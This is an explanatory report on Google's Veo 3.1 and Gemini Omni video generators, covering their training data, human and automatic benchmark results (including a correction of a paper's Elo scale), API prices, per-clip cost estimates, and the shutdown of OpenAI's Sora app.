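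Enlarging the picture can also worsen its synchronisation with the sound. Alibaba's system enlarges the picture to about 2,000 pixels across and leaves the audio unchanged. In the team's tests, this raised an automatic video-quality score from 0.657 to 0.693, but it also raised the measure of mistiming from 0.135 to 0.173. The loss of synchronisation was small, and the timing was still better than before the extra training to improve it.

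Fortin explains that when Veo works from reference images, it generates the full vertical frame without cropping, so a vertical video has as many pixels as a widescreen one.

### How Gemini Omni differs

Veo 3.1 accepts text and images, and takes video only to extend a clip that Veo made. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), the original Omni Flash also accepts audio and existing footage, and users can refine an edit over several instructions. Inputs vary by version and service, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview* lists no audio input but allows up to ten images per prompt. At launch, Google held back the ability to change what people in a video say, while it studied how to offer it safely. *Video generation in the Gemini API* still recommends Google's Veo 3.1 to developers who want to extend scenes or specify the last frame. The Omni card describes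 a transformer and does not mention diffusion, so the noise-removal process described for Veo may not apply to the clips that free users have made since September.

### What Google discloses about the training data

Google trained Veo 3 on video, audio and images. Its Gemini models captioned this material at several levels of detail, and some of the captions were meant to expose Veo 3 to a wider range of concepts. Google then filtered out unsafe captions and personally identifying information, and removed videos that failed its quality, safety or compliance checks. According to the Veo 3 model card, Google trained the model on its own chips, called TPUs.

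Detailed captions teach the network which words go with which sights and sounds. For LTX-2, HaCohen and colleagues built a captioning system that describes camera movement, lighting, music and background noise, transcribes speech, and notes the speaker's language and accent. A model trained on such captions has seen labeled examples of what a user might ask for, such as a tracking shot or a particular accent. This is probably why Google's advice to mention camera, lighting and dialogue in Vids prompts works.

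In its two publications on Veo 3, Google does not name the sources of its training data, give the number of hours of video, or state whether the videos' owners gave permission. Outsiders therefore cannot use these documents to check whether Veo was trained on a given film or channel. Alibaba's team was more open, listing seven public collections, including AudioSet and VGGSound, though it also used internal data that it did not describe.

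Google takes two measures to reduce copying. It removed videos with closely similar content from the training data, even when the files were not identical, because a model trained repeatedly on the same scene is more likely to reproduce it. Google also checks finished clips for memorisation, meaning output that repeats training material, and tells developers that this reduces privacy and copyright risks. Both measures concern the model's output, not whether Google was entitled to use the videos in the first place.

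Google also tested what kinds of people Veo 3 shows when a prompt doesn't specify their appearance. For its technical report, it generated 16 videos for each of 140 professions, 2,240 in all, and sorted the people in them by apparent skin tone, age and gender. Veo 3 tended to show people with lighter skin when the prompt did not mention race. Google gives no percentages and does not say whether the training videos, their captions or a later stage caused this.

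## Benchmarks and human ratings of Veo 3.1

Veo 3.1 came first in two comparisons of models that generate video with sound, one from December 2025 and one from April 2026. Google ran neither. In the first, human judges preferred Veo's clips to those of four other models, and in the second, its speech scored higher than any other model's. It did much worse at sound effects and at playing particular notes, and it often got physics wrong. None of the tests described here covers Gemini Omni, which free Vids users have had since September 2026.

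### Two ways to grade a clip

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare models. For video, they write prompts, have each model generate clips from them, and grade the clips.

One method is to show people two clips made from the same prompt and ask which is better. People find this easier than scoring each clip, and they do it more consistently, according to *AVGen-Bench* (Zhou, Lai and colleagues, 2026). But the answer shows only which clip they preferred, and both may be bad. Zhou and colleagues therefore did not use pairs to judge lettering, because two clips full of gibberish would have tied. Human judges are also slow and expensive, so these tests tend to use few prompts.

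The other method is automatic evaluation. Some programs measure a single property, such as sharpness or the delay between a movement and its sound. Researchers also use multimodal language models, which can answer questions about a clip because they process video and audio as well as text. These models can grade thousands of clips, but they usually process only a few frames a second and can miss a brief flicker or a slightly late sound.

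Automatic scores can also match human ratings on average but fail to show which clips people rate higher. In *Omni-Judge*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six doctoral students rate 300 clips from Veo 3, the version before 3.1, on a scale from 1 to 5, and had a language model, Qwen3-Omni, rate the same clips. For video quality, the students' average was 4.49 and the model's was 4.53, but the rank correlation between their ratings was −0.04, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

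General-purpose models are also poor at detecting when sound, picture and text don't match. *AVBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested them on deliberate mismatches, such as a soundtrack shifted by less than a second or a caption with a few words changed. ImageBind, a widely used program, was right about sound and picture 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing. Qwen2-Audio, a language model, scored 25% on sound and text because it tended to answer yes whether or not they matched. The team's own evaluator, trained on 100,000 examples, reached 98.2% on sound and picture. Its training used the same kinds of artificial error as the test, so it may do less well on the mistakes that video models actually make.

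### What human judges chose in December 2025

*T2AV-Compass* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the fullest human comparison that includes Veo 3.1. Its benchmark has 500 prompts. For 400 of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro added details of movement, sound and camera work to prompts from public collections, which raised the average length from 54 to 154 text tokens (words or parts of words). People then removed prompts that were illogical, too long or against the rules. For the other 100, Gemini described short YouTube clips and people corrected the descriptions, so these prompts ask only for things that a camera has recorded.

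Human judges rated a small subset, called Arena50, with 50 prompts and five models: Veo 3.1, Alibaba's Wan 2.6, PixVerse V5.5, and two open models, Ovi 1.1 and JavisDiT. Each model made one clip per prompt, for a total of 250. Five trained annotators compared the clips in pairs and had to pick one winner for following the prompt and one for realism, which covered movement, continuity and the fit between sound and picture.

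Veo 3.1 won 89.45% of its comparisons. Wan 2.6 came second with 72.54%, followed by PixVerse with 52.24%, Ovi with 38.92% and JavisDiT with 1.63%. Head to head, Veo beat Wan 76.5% of the time.

The overall figure is somewhat inflated because JavisDiT, one of Veo's four opponents, lost almost every time. Veo's average win rate against the other three is about 86%. The judges also didn't compare Veo with OpenAI's Sora 2, Kuaishou's Kling 2.6 or ByteDance's Seedance 1.5 Pro, which were among its closest rivals in the automatic part of the benchmark.

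Cao and colleagues give no margin of error for the head-to-head results. For each prompt, the annotators judged four randomly drawn pairs out of the ten possible among five models. If all five annotators judged the same four pairs, Veo was compared with Wan on only about 20 prompts, and the 76.5% could be off by as much as 19 percentage points in either direction, which would still leave Veo ahead.

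### What a gap of 404.6 Elo points means

Cao and colleagues also turned the votes into Elo scores, a rating system best known from chess. Veo 3.1 scored 2607.2 and Wan 2.6 scored 2202.6, a gap of 404.6 points. The usual formula converts a gap into an expected share of wins:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

Here $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings. With a gap of 404.6, the exponent is −1.0115 and the result is 0.911, so Veo should have beaten Wan about 91% of the time, but it won 76.5%.

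The judges did not behave strangely. The discrepancy comes from the scale. Cao and colleagues first fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength $\theta$ and sets the chance of winning as

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{\theta_A}}{e^{\theta_A} + e^{\theta_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}$$

They then converted strengths into ratings, with Ovi fixed at 1500:

$$R_A = 1500 + 400\,(\theta_A - \theta_{\text{Ovi}})$$

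This model uses powers of $e$ (about 2.718), while the usual Elo formula uses powers of 10. Getting ordinary Elo points would have required multiplying by $400/\ln 10$, or about 174, instead of 400, so the rating gaps are 2.3 times as large as they would be on the usual scale. Dividing 404.6 by 400 gives a difference in strength of 1.0115, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to 73.3%, much closer to the observed 76.5%. On the usual scale, Veo led Wan by about 176 points.

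| Veo 3.1 against | Published gap | Usual Elo formula | Formula matching the paper's scale | Observed wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.6 | 404.6 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 76.5% |
| PixVerse V5.5 | 802.3 | 99.0% | 88.1% | 85.4% |
| Ovi 1.1 | 1,107.2 | 99.8% | 94.1% | 95.6% |
| JavisDiT | 2,398.0 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.4% |

The small remaining differences arise because each model has a single strength value, which has to fit its results against all four opponents. The paper states that a 400-point lead implies a 90.9% chance of winning. That is true of ordinary Elo but not of the scores the paper publishes, so its 2607.2 is not comparable with an Elo score from another leaderboard.

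### A narrow lead in the automatic scores

For the automatic part, Cao and colleagues ran 15 systems on the full set of prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the clips. It worked through a checklist of questions drawn from each prompt, and also rated how realistic the picture and sound were. It had to write out its reasons before giving a score. These are the results for five of the leading systems, out of 100:

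| Model | Average | Picture follows prompt | Realistic picture | Sound follows prompt | Realistic sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 70.29 | 76.15 | 87.14 | 67.90 | 49.95 |
| Sora 2 | 69.83 | 74.93 | 85.53 | 72.86 | 46.01 |
| Kling 2.6 | 68.16 | 73.72 | 87.98 | 63.89 | 47.03 |
| Wan 2.6 | 67.68 | 78.52 | 82.05 | 74.95 | 35.18 |
| Seedance 1.5 | 66.24 | 60.96 | 88.94 | 61.22 | 53.84 |

Veo has the highest average but does not come first in any other column. It leads Sora 2 by 0.46 points, too little to show which model is better, because Gemini's scores varied by up to about 1% when it graded the same clips three times.

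Google also makes both Veo 3.1 and Gemini, the model that graded the clips. Cao and colleagues warn that this kind of judge may favour certain visual styles or sounds. As a check, they compared Gemini's ranking of the five models in Arena50 with the human ranking, and the two matched. But those five models differ widely in quality, so the match doesn't show that Gemini can distinguish models half a point apart. Some of the researchers work on Kuaishou's Kling, which came third, so they show no obvious sign of favouring their own product.

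The detailed scores are more useful for writing prompts. Veo had the highest score of all 15 systems for ordinary movement, 67.48, but scored only 52.50 for requested camera movements, compared with 75.62 for Wan 2.6. Google advises Vids users to describe the camera, but Veo may often not follow that part of the prompt. Veo scored 79.39 for speech but 57.98 for sound effects.

Gemini also graded 100 real videos to estimate the highest score a model could expect. Real footage scored 90.41 for movement and interaction, while the best model scored 65.14 and Veo's four scores in that group averaged about 61. In visual style and mood, the best generated clips scored about as well as real ones. Real recordings scored only 83.50 for sound effects, so Gemini is probably too strict there.

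Gemini's ratings were least reliable for realistic sound, on which every model did badly. On a five-point scale, they differed from the human average by 1.42 points for sound, compared with 0.94 for realistic pictures. The annotators also disagreed more with one another about sound. Generated sound may well be worse than the picture, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

Prompts with more events failed more often. Wan 2.6 failed on 22% of prompts with one event and 63% of those with four or more. Cao and colleagues describe the same trend in the other models they analysed, so someone who can generate only a few eight-second clips would probably get better results by asking for one action in each.

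### Speech, lettering and music

Zhou and colleagues, from two Chinese universities and Microsoft Research Asia, tested specific skills with 235 prompts for tasks such as advertisements, cooking videos and chemistry demonstrations. GPT-5.2 drafted most of the prompts, and people selected the best. They tested two versions of Veo 3.1, Fast and a slower one they call Quality. Scores in the table are out of 100, except movement, which is out of five.

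| Measure | Veo 3.1 Fast | Veo 3.1 Quality | Sora 2 | Best of the 12 systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 94.53 | 96.09 | 88.63 | 96.09 (Veo Quality) |
| Lettering | 75.10 | 76.53 | 74.84 | 76.95 (Wan 2.6) |
| Consistent faces | 52.77 | 52.90 | 51.17 | 57.33 (Kling 2.6) |
| Requested notes | 3.13 | 5.00 | 7.81 | 11.25 (Ovi) |
| Physically plausible movement | 3.68 | 3.74 | 4.05 | 4.05 (Sora 2, LTX-2) |
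| Correct physical outcome | 67.43 | 68.53 | 78.95 | 78.95 (Sora 2) |
| Prompt as a whole | 86.27 | 84.10 | 88.89 | 88.89 (Sora 2) |
| Total | 67.87 | 66.28 | 64.16 | 67.87 (Veo Fast) |

Veo did best on speech. A program transcribed what the characters said, and Gemini 3 Flash compared the transcript with the prompt. The words had to match any script in the prompt. If the prompt only implied that somebody was talking, the speech had to make sense in the scene.

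Veo was also close to the best at lettering on average. Models could generally produce a short title in large letters when the prompt asked for one, but every system turned small text that the prompt hadn't specified, such as on a number plate or a web page in the background, into scribble. For an animated flyer, it is safer to add the date and address with Vids' own text tool than to have Veo draw them.

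The music test measured whether a model could play the requested notes, not whether the result was pleasant. When asked for the piano chords C major, G major, A minor and F major, Veo 3.1 Fast played a rapid, messy run of single notes and octaves. When asked for the guitar note A4 plucked four times, Veo produced several pitches and chords. No system scored above 12, so a free user could reasonably use Veo for background music but not to demonstrate specific notes or chords in a music lesson.

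Ten expert raters judged 85 of the tasks to check the automatic scores. The scores correlated strongly with the raters' judgments on lettering (0.97) and speech (0.83), but less strongly on notes (0.55). The raters agreed little with one another about notes. Zhou and colleagues think this is because almost every clip was bad, which made the clips hard to tell apart.

Veo's first place depends on how the team weighted the total. Picture and sound quality counted for 20%, synchronisation for another 20%, and the average of the first seven rows of the table for 60%. On those seven measures alone, with movement converted to a scale of 100, Sora 2 averages 67.3, Veo Quality 65.4 and Veo Fast 64.7, so someone who cares most about getting the requested content could rank Sora 2 first. Veo overtakes Sora in the total because its picture looked better and its sound was better timed. Timing also explains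 why Veo Fast beat Veo Quality, since its lip movements were off by an average of 2.39 frames, compared with 3.59 for Quality.

### Physical plausibility

Two of the measures in *AVGen-Bench* concern physics. In the first, a program called VideoPhy2-AutoEval rated how smoothly objects moved and how believable their paths were, with 4 as the pass mark. Both versions of Veo 3.1 scored below 4, and Fast had the lowest score of all 12 systems. Ovi, a much weaker model overall, scored higher than either with 3.93. Part of the reason may be that a model that shows less movement has fewer chances to get it wrong, but Zhou and colleagues did not test this.

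The second measure is about what happens in the scene. The prompts described how an experiment began but left out the result. One described a Newton's cradle, the desk toy with a row of hanging steel balls, without saying how many balls should swing out on the far side. Gemini listed what a viewer ought to see and checked whether it appeared. Almost every model wrongly depicted sodium dropping into water. Sodium is lighter than water and floats, but the models tended to show it sinking or just changing colour.

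Veo Quality came second on this measure, about ten points behind Sora 2. Scores vary when the same clips are graded again. Three repeat gradings of the Veo Fast clips gave scores from 69.2 to 73.1, all above the 67.4 in the main results. Even the highest of these is well below Sora 2's 78.95, so Sora 2's lead is probably real.

Cao and colleagues gave Veo a much higher score, 87.14, for visual realism. They checked for jittery motion, distorted bodies and objects that vanish between frames. A clip of sodium sinking smoothly through clear water would pass all these checks. Veo's clips can look convincing even when the science is wrong, which matters more in a science lesson than in a greeting card.

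### Results for Veo 3 are not results for Veo 3.1

Several studies that seem to be about Veo 3.1, the free model, tested its predecessor. Google promised that Veo 3.1 would have richer sound and follow prompts more closely, so the older results may understate its performance. They are still useful because they cover conditions that the tests of Veo 3.1 leave out.

One of these is short prompts. Liang and colleagues used 300 prompts that real people wrote for video generators, and over 70% had fewer than 20 words. These are probably closer to what a casual Vids user types than a 154-token description is. The six students rated Veo 3 above Sora 2 on four of nine measures. Veo led on video quality (4.49 to 4.32) and visual appeal (4.22 to 3.81), and more narrowly on timing and how pleasant the sound was. Sora led on matching the picture to the prompt (4.73 to 4.45) and audio quality (4.19 to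 3.98), and by less than 0.1 on the other three. Both models got some of their lowest marks for timing. In one of Veo's clips, the sound of typing continued while the hands on the keyboard stayed still.

*VABench* (Hua, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 778 text prompts and 521 images. The image tests resemble what Vids users do when they animate a photo. The tables list "veo3", but the model was Veo 3 Fast. In the image tests, its videos passed 79.8% of the checklist questions about the picture and 85.8% of those about the sound, the best results among the nine systems, though Wan 2.5 had much better timing. No model could reliably produce different sounds on the left and right when asked.

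All of these scores were computed automatically. Hua and colleagues checked them against six professional evaluators, but only for three of the systems. They report a strong correlation, which means little with three data points, because random scores would put three systems in the right order one time in six.

Yang and colleagues got less favourable results with 470 prompts about people. Veo 3 Fast had the second-best lip synchronisation of five models on the easier prompts. But it came fourth for speaking the right words, with 77.5 against 91.6 for Wan 2.6, and last for matching the picture to the prompt. This seems to contradict the excellent speech scores in *AVGen-Bench*. Google may have improved speech in Veo 3.1, or the results may differ because Yang and colleagues took off marks for any extra words, while Zhou and colleagues accepted unscripted speech if it suited the scene.

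Scores are comparable only within the same benchmark, even when different benchmarks use the same measuring tool. Cao and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both used a program called Synchformer to measure the delay between sound and picture in Veo 3.1. Cao and colleagues got 0.68, while Zhou and colleagues got 0.21 for Fast and 0.24 for Quality. The teams used different prompts and may have processed the clips differently.

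### When developers grade their own models

*SkyReels-V4* (Skywork AI, 2026) reports that its developer's own model is better than Veo 3.1. The test, as reported, was larger than any of the others, with over 2,000 prompts and 50 evaluators experienced in video production, sound engineering or content creation. They rated clips from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs, with ties allowed. SkyReels-V4 had the highest average score, ahead of Veo 3.1, Kling 2.6, Seedance 1.5 Pro and Wan 2.6. It did best at following prompts and at movement, and its advantage in sound was modest.

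SkyReels-V4's developers had a conflict of interest that a large panel does not remove, because they made the choices that came before the voting. They wrote the benchmark and included many multi-shot scenes, a type of video they had built the model to generate. Their system also has a tool that rewrites a user's prompt into the format the model was trained on. The paper does not state whether Veo's prompts were similarly rewritten, or whether evaluators knew which model had made each clip. The panel compared SkyReels-V4 with Kling 2.6 and Seedance 1.5, although the paper mentions that Kling 3.0 and Seedance 2.0 came out in February 2026.

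The result may still be true, and a public vote partly supports it. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs an online arena where visitors choose between clips. On 18 March 2026, SkyReels-V4 ranked first there for generating video with sound from text, ahead of Kling 3.0 and Veo 3.1. For video generated from an image, it ranked fourth with sound and seventh without. The developers' claim that it beats Veo therefore looks justified for text prompts, but the arena gives less support for the claim that it is better overall.

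### How old the rankings are

The arena result also means that Veo 3.1 was not the leading model for text prompts two weeks before Google made it free. By then, the models it had beaten in December were out of date. Kuaishou released Kling 3.0 on 6 February and ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 on 12 February, and neither model appears in *T2AV-Compass* or *AVGen-Bench*.

A ranking from March can't show where Veo 3.1 stands in December 2026, and it doesn't include Gemini Omni, which came out later. Google promises improvements in Omni, such as clearer lettering and better physics, that address weaknesses researchers found in Veo, but the tests of Veo don't show whether Omni delivers them.

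### From the test to the Vids editor

Zhou and colleagues made their clips through Google's API, not in Vids. They set Veo to eight seconds at 720p, the format press reports gave for free clips in April. Google has not said whether Vids ran the standard model or Fast. In the test, the two versions differed little in content, scoring within about two points of each other on every measure out of 100, but the choice of version did affect lip movements.

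The number of attempts could matter more. In Arena50 each model had one try per prompt, so the result shows what a user might get from a single generation. Other tests may allow several tries and keep the best, as companies can when they choose clips for an advertisement. If half of a model's clips were good, the best of four would be good 94% of the time. In April, however, four attempts at one shot would have used 40% of a free user's monthly allowance.

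## Price lists, cost estimates and the closure of Sora

The 80 seconds of video in the free allowance would have cost between $4 and $32 at the prices Google charged developers in April 2026, depending on the version of Veo 3.1. Google has not disclosed what it costs to make the clips. The closest public evidence concerns Sora, the video app from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Press reports put Sora's daily cost at between $1 million and $15 million. OpenAI announced the app's closure nine days before Google's offer.

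### What a developer would have paid

Developers who use Veo through the API pay for each second of finished video and get no free clips. In late March, Google charged $0.40 a second for standard Veo 3.1 at 720p or 1080p, and $0.60 at 4K. Veo 3.1 Fast cost $0.15 a second, or $0.35 at 4K.

Google then made two changes within two weeks. It introduced the cheaper Veo 3.1 Lite at $0.05 a second for 720p and $0.08 for 1080p, and on 7 April it cut the price of Fast to $0.10 for 720p, $0.12 for 1080p and $0.30 for 4K. The Decoder's *Google's Veo 3.1 Lite cuts video generation costs by more than half* lists the old and new prices and notes that Google did not explain how the three versions differ in quality. In *Build with Veo 3.1 Lite, our most cost-effective video generation model*, Google promised the speed of Fast at less than half the cost. The price claim was true for only a few days, because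 from 7 April Lite cost exactly half as much as Fast at 720p and two thirds as much at 1080p.

The table prices the free allowance at each rate, assuming eight-second clips at 720p.

| Version of Veo 3.1 | Price per second | One clip | Ten clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $0.40 | $3.20 | $32.00 |
| Fast, until 6 April | $0.15 | $1.20 | $12.00 |
| Fast, from 7 April | $0.10 | $0.80 | $8.00 |
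| Lite | $0.05 | $0.40 | $4.00 |

Google has not said which version Vids used, but it was probably not Lite alone, so $8 or $32 is a better guess than $4.

The later allowances were worth less. Google Cloud priced the first Gemini Omni Flash at $0.10 per second of video, and TechRepublic reported about the same for Omni 1.1 at 720p, with rough 360p previews at $0.03. At $0.10 per second, October's six ten-second clips would cost $6. Nangia then announced a 30% price cut with Omni 1.2. Google bills for this model in tokens. TrustList, a software directory that cites Google's price list, lists 5,792 tokens per second of 720p video at $12 per million tokens, or just under seven cents a second. Three 15-second clips a month, the allowance reported in November, would cost a developer $3.13. If free users still had six clips, the total would be $6.26.

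Free clips in Vids have been 1080p since September, so the 720p rates slightly understate their value. TrustList lists Omni 1.2 video upscaled to 1080p at $0.104 a second, which raises the value of three clips to $4.68.

If Vids used the standard Veo in April, the list price of a month's free video fell by about 90% in seven months, from $32 to $3.13 at 720p. The smaller allowance explains only about half of that drop, because 45 seconds of standard Veo would still have cost $18. The rest comes from a newer model's lower price per second, and users lose nothing from that reduction.

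### Why a list price is not Google's cost

A list price is what Google asks other companies to pay. It may include a profit, or it may be below cost to attract customers. It can also change much faster than the cost of running a model. The price of Veo 3.1 Fast at 720p fell by a third on 7 April, although Google had not announced a new version. According to PPC Land, the earlier Veo 3 Fast cost $0.40 a second when Google opened it to developers in July 2025. By May 2026 the same model cost $0.10 a second at 720p. More efficient software and competition may each explain some of these price cuts.

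The prices are also not proportional to the amount of video data. Standard Veo 3.1 cost the same at 1080p as at 720p, and 4K, which has nine times as many pixels as 720p, cost one and a half times as much. Some large customers also pay less than the list price because they negotiate volume discounts.

Google's subscriptions show how far its list prices can be from what it needs to charge. In April an AI Ultra subscriber could make 1,000 clips a month in Vids. Ultra cost about $250 a month and included much else, while a developer would have paid $400 for 1,000 eight-second clips with Lite and $3,200 with the standard model. Google must have expected most subscribers to make far fewer than 1,000 clips, had costs well below the list price, or been prepared to lose money on the heaviest users.

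The cost to Google also depends on what else its chips could be doing. A free clip made on an idle chip costs little more than the electricity, but at a busy hour it may displace work for a paying customer. All the leading AI companies were short of processing power in March 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*.

### Computing and electricity per clip

The most widely repeated estimate of what a clip costs to make is for OpenAI's Sora 2. According to Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs*, Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at the investment firm Cantor Fitzgerald, told Forbes that a ten-second clip might cost OpenAI about $1.30. He assumed that each clip took 40 minutes of total chip time, for example ten minutes on four chips at once, and that renting a chip cost just under $2 an hour.

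The $1.30 figure is an estimate from outside the company. The usual check is to compare it with the $1 OpenAI charged developers for a ten-second Sora 2 clip. This is weak support, even though the figures are close, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether it was selling at around cost.

Researchers can measure open models directly by running them on their own hardware. The table gives electricity estimates based on the LTX-2 team's timings for its own model and Wan 2.2-14B, assuming 40 steps of noise removal per clip and an Nvidia H100 chip running at its full 700 watts. Mathivanan's 40 minutes is converted to electricity in the same way.

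| Model | Clip | Chip time | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-2 | 121 frames, about 5 seconds | 49 seconds | 0.009 kWh |
| Wan 2.2-14B | 121 frames, about 5 seconds | 15 minutes | 0.17 kWh |
| Sora 2 | 10 seconds | 40 minutes (analyst's assumption) | 0.47 kWh |

These rough figures cover only the chips. They leave out cooling, the rest of the server, and the work of reading the prompt and decoding the result. The highest figure per second of video is about 25 times the lowest, so the choice of model matters far more than the length of the clip.

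None of the three is Veo, which outsiders cannot run on their own machines. The waiting times Google gives developers include time in a queue and don't show how many chips were working. If Veo 3.1 used as much electricity per second of video as one of these models, the April allowance of 80 seconds took between 0.15 and 3.7 kWh a month. The higher figure is enough to run a ten-watt light bulb for about two weeks.

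### Sora's six months as an app

OpenAI first showed Sora in February 2024 and released it to the public that December. It launched the Sora app at the end of September 2025, with a new model, Sora 2. Users typed a prompt and received a ten-second clip a few minutes later, and they could upload their faces to appear in it. OpenAI wanted to build a social network around these clips. The app was invitation-only, but it reached the top of Apple's App Store within a week, and Axios reported that it reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had.

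Interest in Sora faded quickly. Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch* reports, using data from the analytics firm Appfigures, that monthly downloads rose from 0.5 million in September to 2.5 million in October and 3.2 million in November, then fell to 2.2 million in December and 1.2 million in January. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) notes that December is usually a good month for apps.

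Downloads count new installations, so they can fall while existing users stay, but Sora was losing users too. *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI’s Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT* (Jin and Toonkel, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account. It cites data from Similarweb, another analytics firm, showing about a million users worldwide soon after the launch and fewer than 500,000 in the following months. Kotaku specifies that the million were daily users.

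Those who stayed spent little in the app. By January, according to ForkLog, Sora had been downloaded 9.6 million times and users had spent $1.4 million, about 15 cents per download. OpenAI earned more from its general subscriptions. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that ChatGPT Plus, at $20 a month, included a limited number of 15-second clips, and ChatGPT Pro, at $200, included clips of up to 25 seconds at 1080p.

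On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the Sora app and API. A spokesperson told Engadget that the company was narrowing its focus while demand for computing grew, and that the Sora researchers would work on simulating the physical world for robotics. In another statement, to Jin and Toonkel, OpenAI said it was giving its computing power to whatever produced the most long-term economic value.

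Jin and Toonkel add reasons that OpenAI did not give publicly. The company was about to finish a new AI model, code-named Spud, and needed chips for the coding and business products that would run on it. It was losing ground to Anthropic in those markets and preparing to go public. Some researchers were surprised by Sora's share of the chips, which they could see on an internal dashboard. OpenAI had also been about to train a new video model for ChatGPT, but cancelled it after working out the cost. It had at first planned to keep selling video through ChatGPT, but dropped that plan too.

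OpenAI did not give closing dates for Sora at first. *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on Sora After Burning $1 Million a Day* (2026), an article on the little-known site AI Newspaper Today, reported that the apps would close on 26 April and the API in September.

The closure also ended OpenAI's partnership with Disney. In December 2025 Disney had agreed to let Sora users put more than 200 of its characters into their clips, and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported that the deal consisted entirely of stock warrants, which are rights to buy shares, with no cash licence fee. According to an Axios source, no money changed hands. Many Disney executives heard of the closure less than an hour before the public did, although Disney had expected to start using a business version of Sora that spring.

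### $15 million or $1 million a day

News stories about the closure gave two very different figures for what Sora cost. Each has a single origin.

The larger figure is a Forbes estimate of spending, published when only a small number of users had access to the app. Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) repeated it when the app closed, as did the investment research firm Sacra, which converted it to $5.4 billion a year. Forbes used Mathivanan's $1.30 per clip. At that price, $15 million a day would pay for about 11.5 million clips, or 11 or 12 for each of the million people who used Sora daily at its peak. Futurism warned that the estimate depended on several numbers that kept changing, including chip prices and the number of videos. Bill Peebles, who led Sora, called its economics "completely unsustainable" in October 2025 but did not confirm any amount.

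The smaller figure comes from Jin and Toonkel, who cited one unnamed person familiar with the matter. It is a loss, or costs minus income, but some later articles described it as a cost. The Decoder wrote that the app was costing OpenAI around $1 million a day, and AI Newspaper Today called the sum operating costs.

The number of clips is a better explanation than income for the gap of $14 million a day. At $1.30 each, a million dollars a day pays for about 770,000 clips, or one and a half for each of 500,000 users, which is believable for an app that people had grown tired of. The cost per clip may also have fallen, or never have been as high as $1.30. Income could not have closed the gap, since everything users spent in the app up to January would have covered it for less than three hours, and OpenAI would have needed about 21 million subscribers paying $20 a month for Sora alone.

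For early 2026, $1 million a day is therefore the more credible figure, though it depends on one anonymous source. Jin and Toonkel do not say whether it includes staff or the training of new models. The $15 million figure may have been roughly right for a few busy weeks in autumn 2025, if people made as many clips as Forbes assumed.

### Free video outside Vids

Sora's free allowance was larger than Vids' has ever been. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, people with an invitation could make about five ten-second videos a day. That is about 1,500 seconds over a 30-day month, almost 19 times the April allowance in Vids. At Mathivanan's estimate of 13 cents a second, a free user who used the full allowance would have cost OpenAI about $195 a month. If Veo cost Google the same per second, a free Vids user would cost it at most $10.40 a month.

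Google also offered free video generation in other products during 2026. On 13 January YouTube added Veo 3.1 to Shorts, its service for short vertical videos, where users could combine three pictures into one clip. PPC Land mentions neither a price nor a limit. Google ran a free promotion in the Gemini app from 30 July to 11 August. By November the app required an Ultra subscription for the new Omni 1.2, but Oberoi reported that Google was bringing it to free users of Flow. Google promised these users control over scenes and step-by-step edits, but Oberoi could not tell whether they would get all of the model's features.

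Someone who used up the clips in Vids could therefore continue generating free videos elsewhere, so Google was giving away more video than the Vids allowance alone.

### Why Google might give clips away

PetaPixel doubted that Google could afford to run Veo. Its article *The Sora Embarrassment is a Reflection of OpenAI’s Juvenile Culture* (2026), published a week before the free offer, argues that if OpenAI spent $15 million a day on Sora, Google probably spent a similar amount on Veo and did not earn it back.

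The argument depends on the Forbes estimate being accurate and on both companies having made about the same number of clips. Free use of Vids alone could hardly have cost as much as Forbes estimated. To reach that amount at 13 cents a second, 43 million people would have had to use all ten clips every month, and in July Google counted only "millions of videos" in Vids over a year. But Veo also ran in YouTube, Flow, the Gemini app and Google's advertising tools, so its total cost could be far higher. Google has not published what it spends on Veo or earns from it.

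Google itself has given the most support to the explanation that free clips lead to subscriptions. In April it told users they could upgrade if they needed more, and in July it brought Omni, its newest model, to Vids only for AI Pro and Ultra subscribers. It has not said how many people upgraded. Its later decisions fit this explanation only partly, because in September it gave everyone the Omni models that had been a reason to pay, and by October AI Plus included no extra clips.

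PPC Land interpreted free generation in Vids as a change of strategy, with Google putting a technology it had been selling to developers into a mass consumer product. In its view, the clips don't need to make money by themselves because they make a larger product more useful. Vids is part of an office suite that Google already sells and, according to Google, has been able to send finished videos straight to YouTube since April. Sora wasn't part of a larger product like this, so its app had to attract its own audience. Sacra's *Why Sora failed* argues that this was a large part of the problem. People watched AI videos on Instagram and TikTok, which have billions of users, while Sora had about five million a month. Sacra also argues that rivals already owned the kind of video data OpenAI had to get through deals with other companies. YouTube gives Google both an audience and a supply of video,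 the two advantages Sacra says OpenAI lacked. However, this is an investment analyst's view of why OpenAI failed, not evidence of what Google intended.

Google's own chips may also make free clips cheaper for the company to provide. Google trained Veo 3 on its TPUs, according to the model card, and presumably runs Veo on them too. A company that designs its own chips avoids paying another chip designer's profit margin. But neither Google's announcements nor the commentators cited here link the free offer to chip costs.

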